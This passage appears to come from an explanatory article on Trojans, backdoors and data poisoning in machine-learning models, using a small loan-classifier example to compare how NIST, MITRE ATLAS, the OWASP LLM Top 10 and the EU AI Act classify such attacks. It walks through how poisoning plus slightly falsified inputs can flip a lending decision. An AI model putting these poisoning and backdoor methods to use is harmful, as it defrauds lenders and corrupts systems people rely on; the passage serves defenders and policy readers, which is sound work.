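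The claim about other attacks is harder to refute, partly because it covers only published work. But an attack without a trigger can use both kinds of control. Suppose an applicant can falsify x₁ and x₂ by at most 0.2 each without arousing suspicion. Changing (0.2, 0.8, 0) to (0.4, 0.6, 0) gives a score of −0.4 on the clean model, so the lender rejects the application. If the applicant first poisons the model with one step on (0.2, 0.8, 0), the same false figures score 0.03 and the lender accepts. The poisoning step alone would also fail. *A Tale of Evil Twins* had already studied such combinations.

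*Truth Serum* is nearly another counterexample. Its attacker poisons the training data and later submits the target record to the trained model. NIST classifies submitting a record as query access, not testing data control, so the attack doesn't strictly contradict the statement.

The statement describes BadNets, but as a general rule about Trojans it could lead a defender to conclude wrongly that securing the training data rules them out. A Trojan needs a changed model and an input that contains the trigger, but the attacker can change the model without using training data and doesn't have to supply the input.

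### How official vocabularies sort the same cases

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks on predictive models first by the property they violate and then by method, with an identifier for each class. The Trojan made with the example (0, 0, 1) is backdoor poisoning, NISTAML.023. The Trojan made by editing w₃ may have the same weights, but it is model poisoning, which has separate identifiers under availability, integrity and supply chain attacks. Labelling (0.2, 0.8, 0) "accept" is targeted poisoning if the attacker wants that loan and availability poisoning if they want a useless model, even though the data and resulting weights are the same. Evasion has its own class, and model inversion belongs under reconstruction. NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has a June 2025 notice of an error on the report page that contains most of the index, so anyone citing these identifiers should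 check for corrections.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's actions, so a single attack can fall under several entries. *Poison AI Model* covers editing weights, training on poisoned data and malicious fine-tuning, whether the effect is narrow or general. *Insert Backdoor Trigger* covers adding the trigger to an input when the model is in use. The edited Trojan falls under both entries, and the poisoned one also falls under *Poison Training Data*.

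This suits the worked example better than NIST's scheme in one respect, because two models with identical weights share the entry for a poisoned model. It fits less well elsewhere. MITRE says that a trigger later activates the weakness created by poisoned data, which doesn't apply to (0.2, 0.8, 0). Its entry for the trigger assumes that the attacker adds it, so that entry wouldn't cover the 2027 Trojan. MITRE's broader category, *Manipulate AI Model*, also includes changes to a model's structure and malware that runs when somebody loads the file, even if it changes none of the model's answers.

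OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on large language models. A three-weight loan classifier is outside the list's scope, so the comparison is only an analogy. The entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* would cover both Trojans and the poisoning without a trigger, since it treats a backdoor as one possible result of poisoning. It defines data poisoning as manipulation of the data used for pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding (turning text into lists of numbers), but it doesn't define model poisoning. In one of its example scenarios, the attacker biases the outputs either by manipulating training data, which changes the model, or by prompt injection, which changes the input. The nearest entry to evasion is LLM01, on prompt injection, and the nearest to inversion is LLM02, on the disclosure of sensitive information.

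OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary, data and model poisoning is now LLM05 and also covers subverted fine-tuning, while LLM04 is now supply chain risk. A policy that refers to "LLM04" without a year is therefore ambiguous. Poisoning moved down one place because another risk, giving AI systems too much power to act, rose from sixth to third, so the lower position doesn't mean that poisoning has become less common. Invicti also reports that an appendix maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS. The mapping can't be one-to-one, because cases that share an OWASP entry fall into several NIST classes.

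Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The article doesn't use the words "backdoor" or "Trojan".

Most of the worked cases still fit the article. The Trojan planted with (0, 0, 1) begins as data poisoning, and an application with x₃ = 1 also seems to fit the article's description of adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model err. Inversion is a confidentiality attack. The edited Trojan is harder to classify, because the article describes model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". That description would cover a tampered model that the lender downloads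 and trains further, but it does not clearly cover a finished model that someone edits. The edited model might instead count as a model flaw or come under the general duty to resist outside interference. Because the article refers to third parties, it is also unclear how it applies to a vendor that plants a Trojan in its own product, which was Liu and colleagues' original example in 2017.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which are mostly stand-alone uses. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028, a 12-month delay according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the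 changes.
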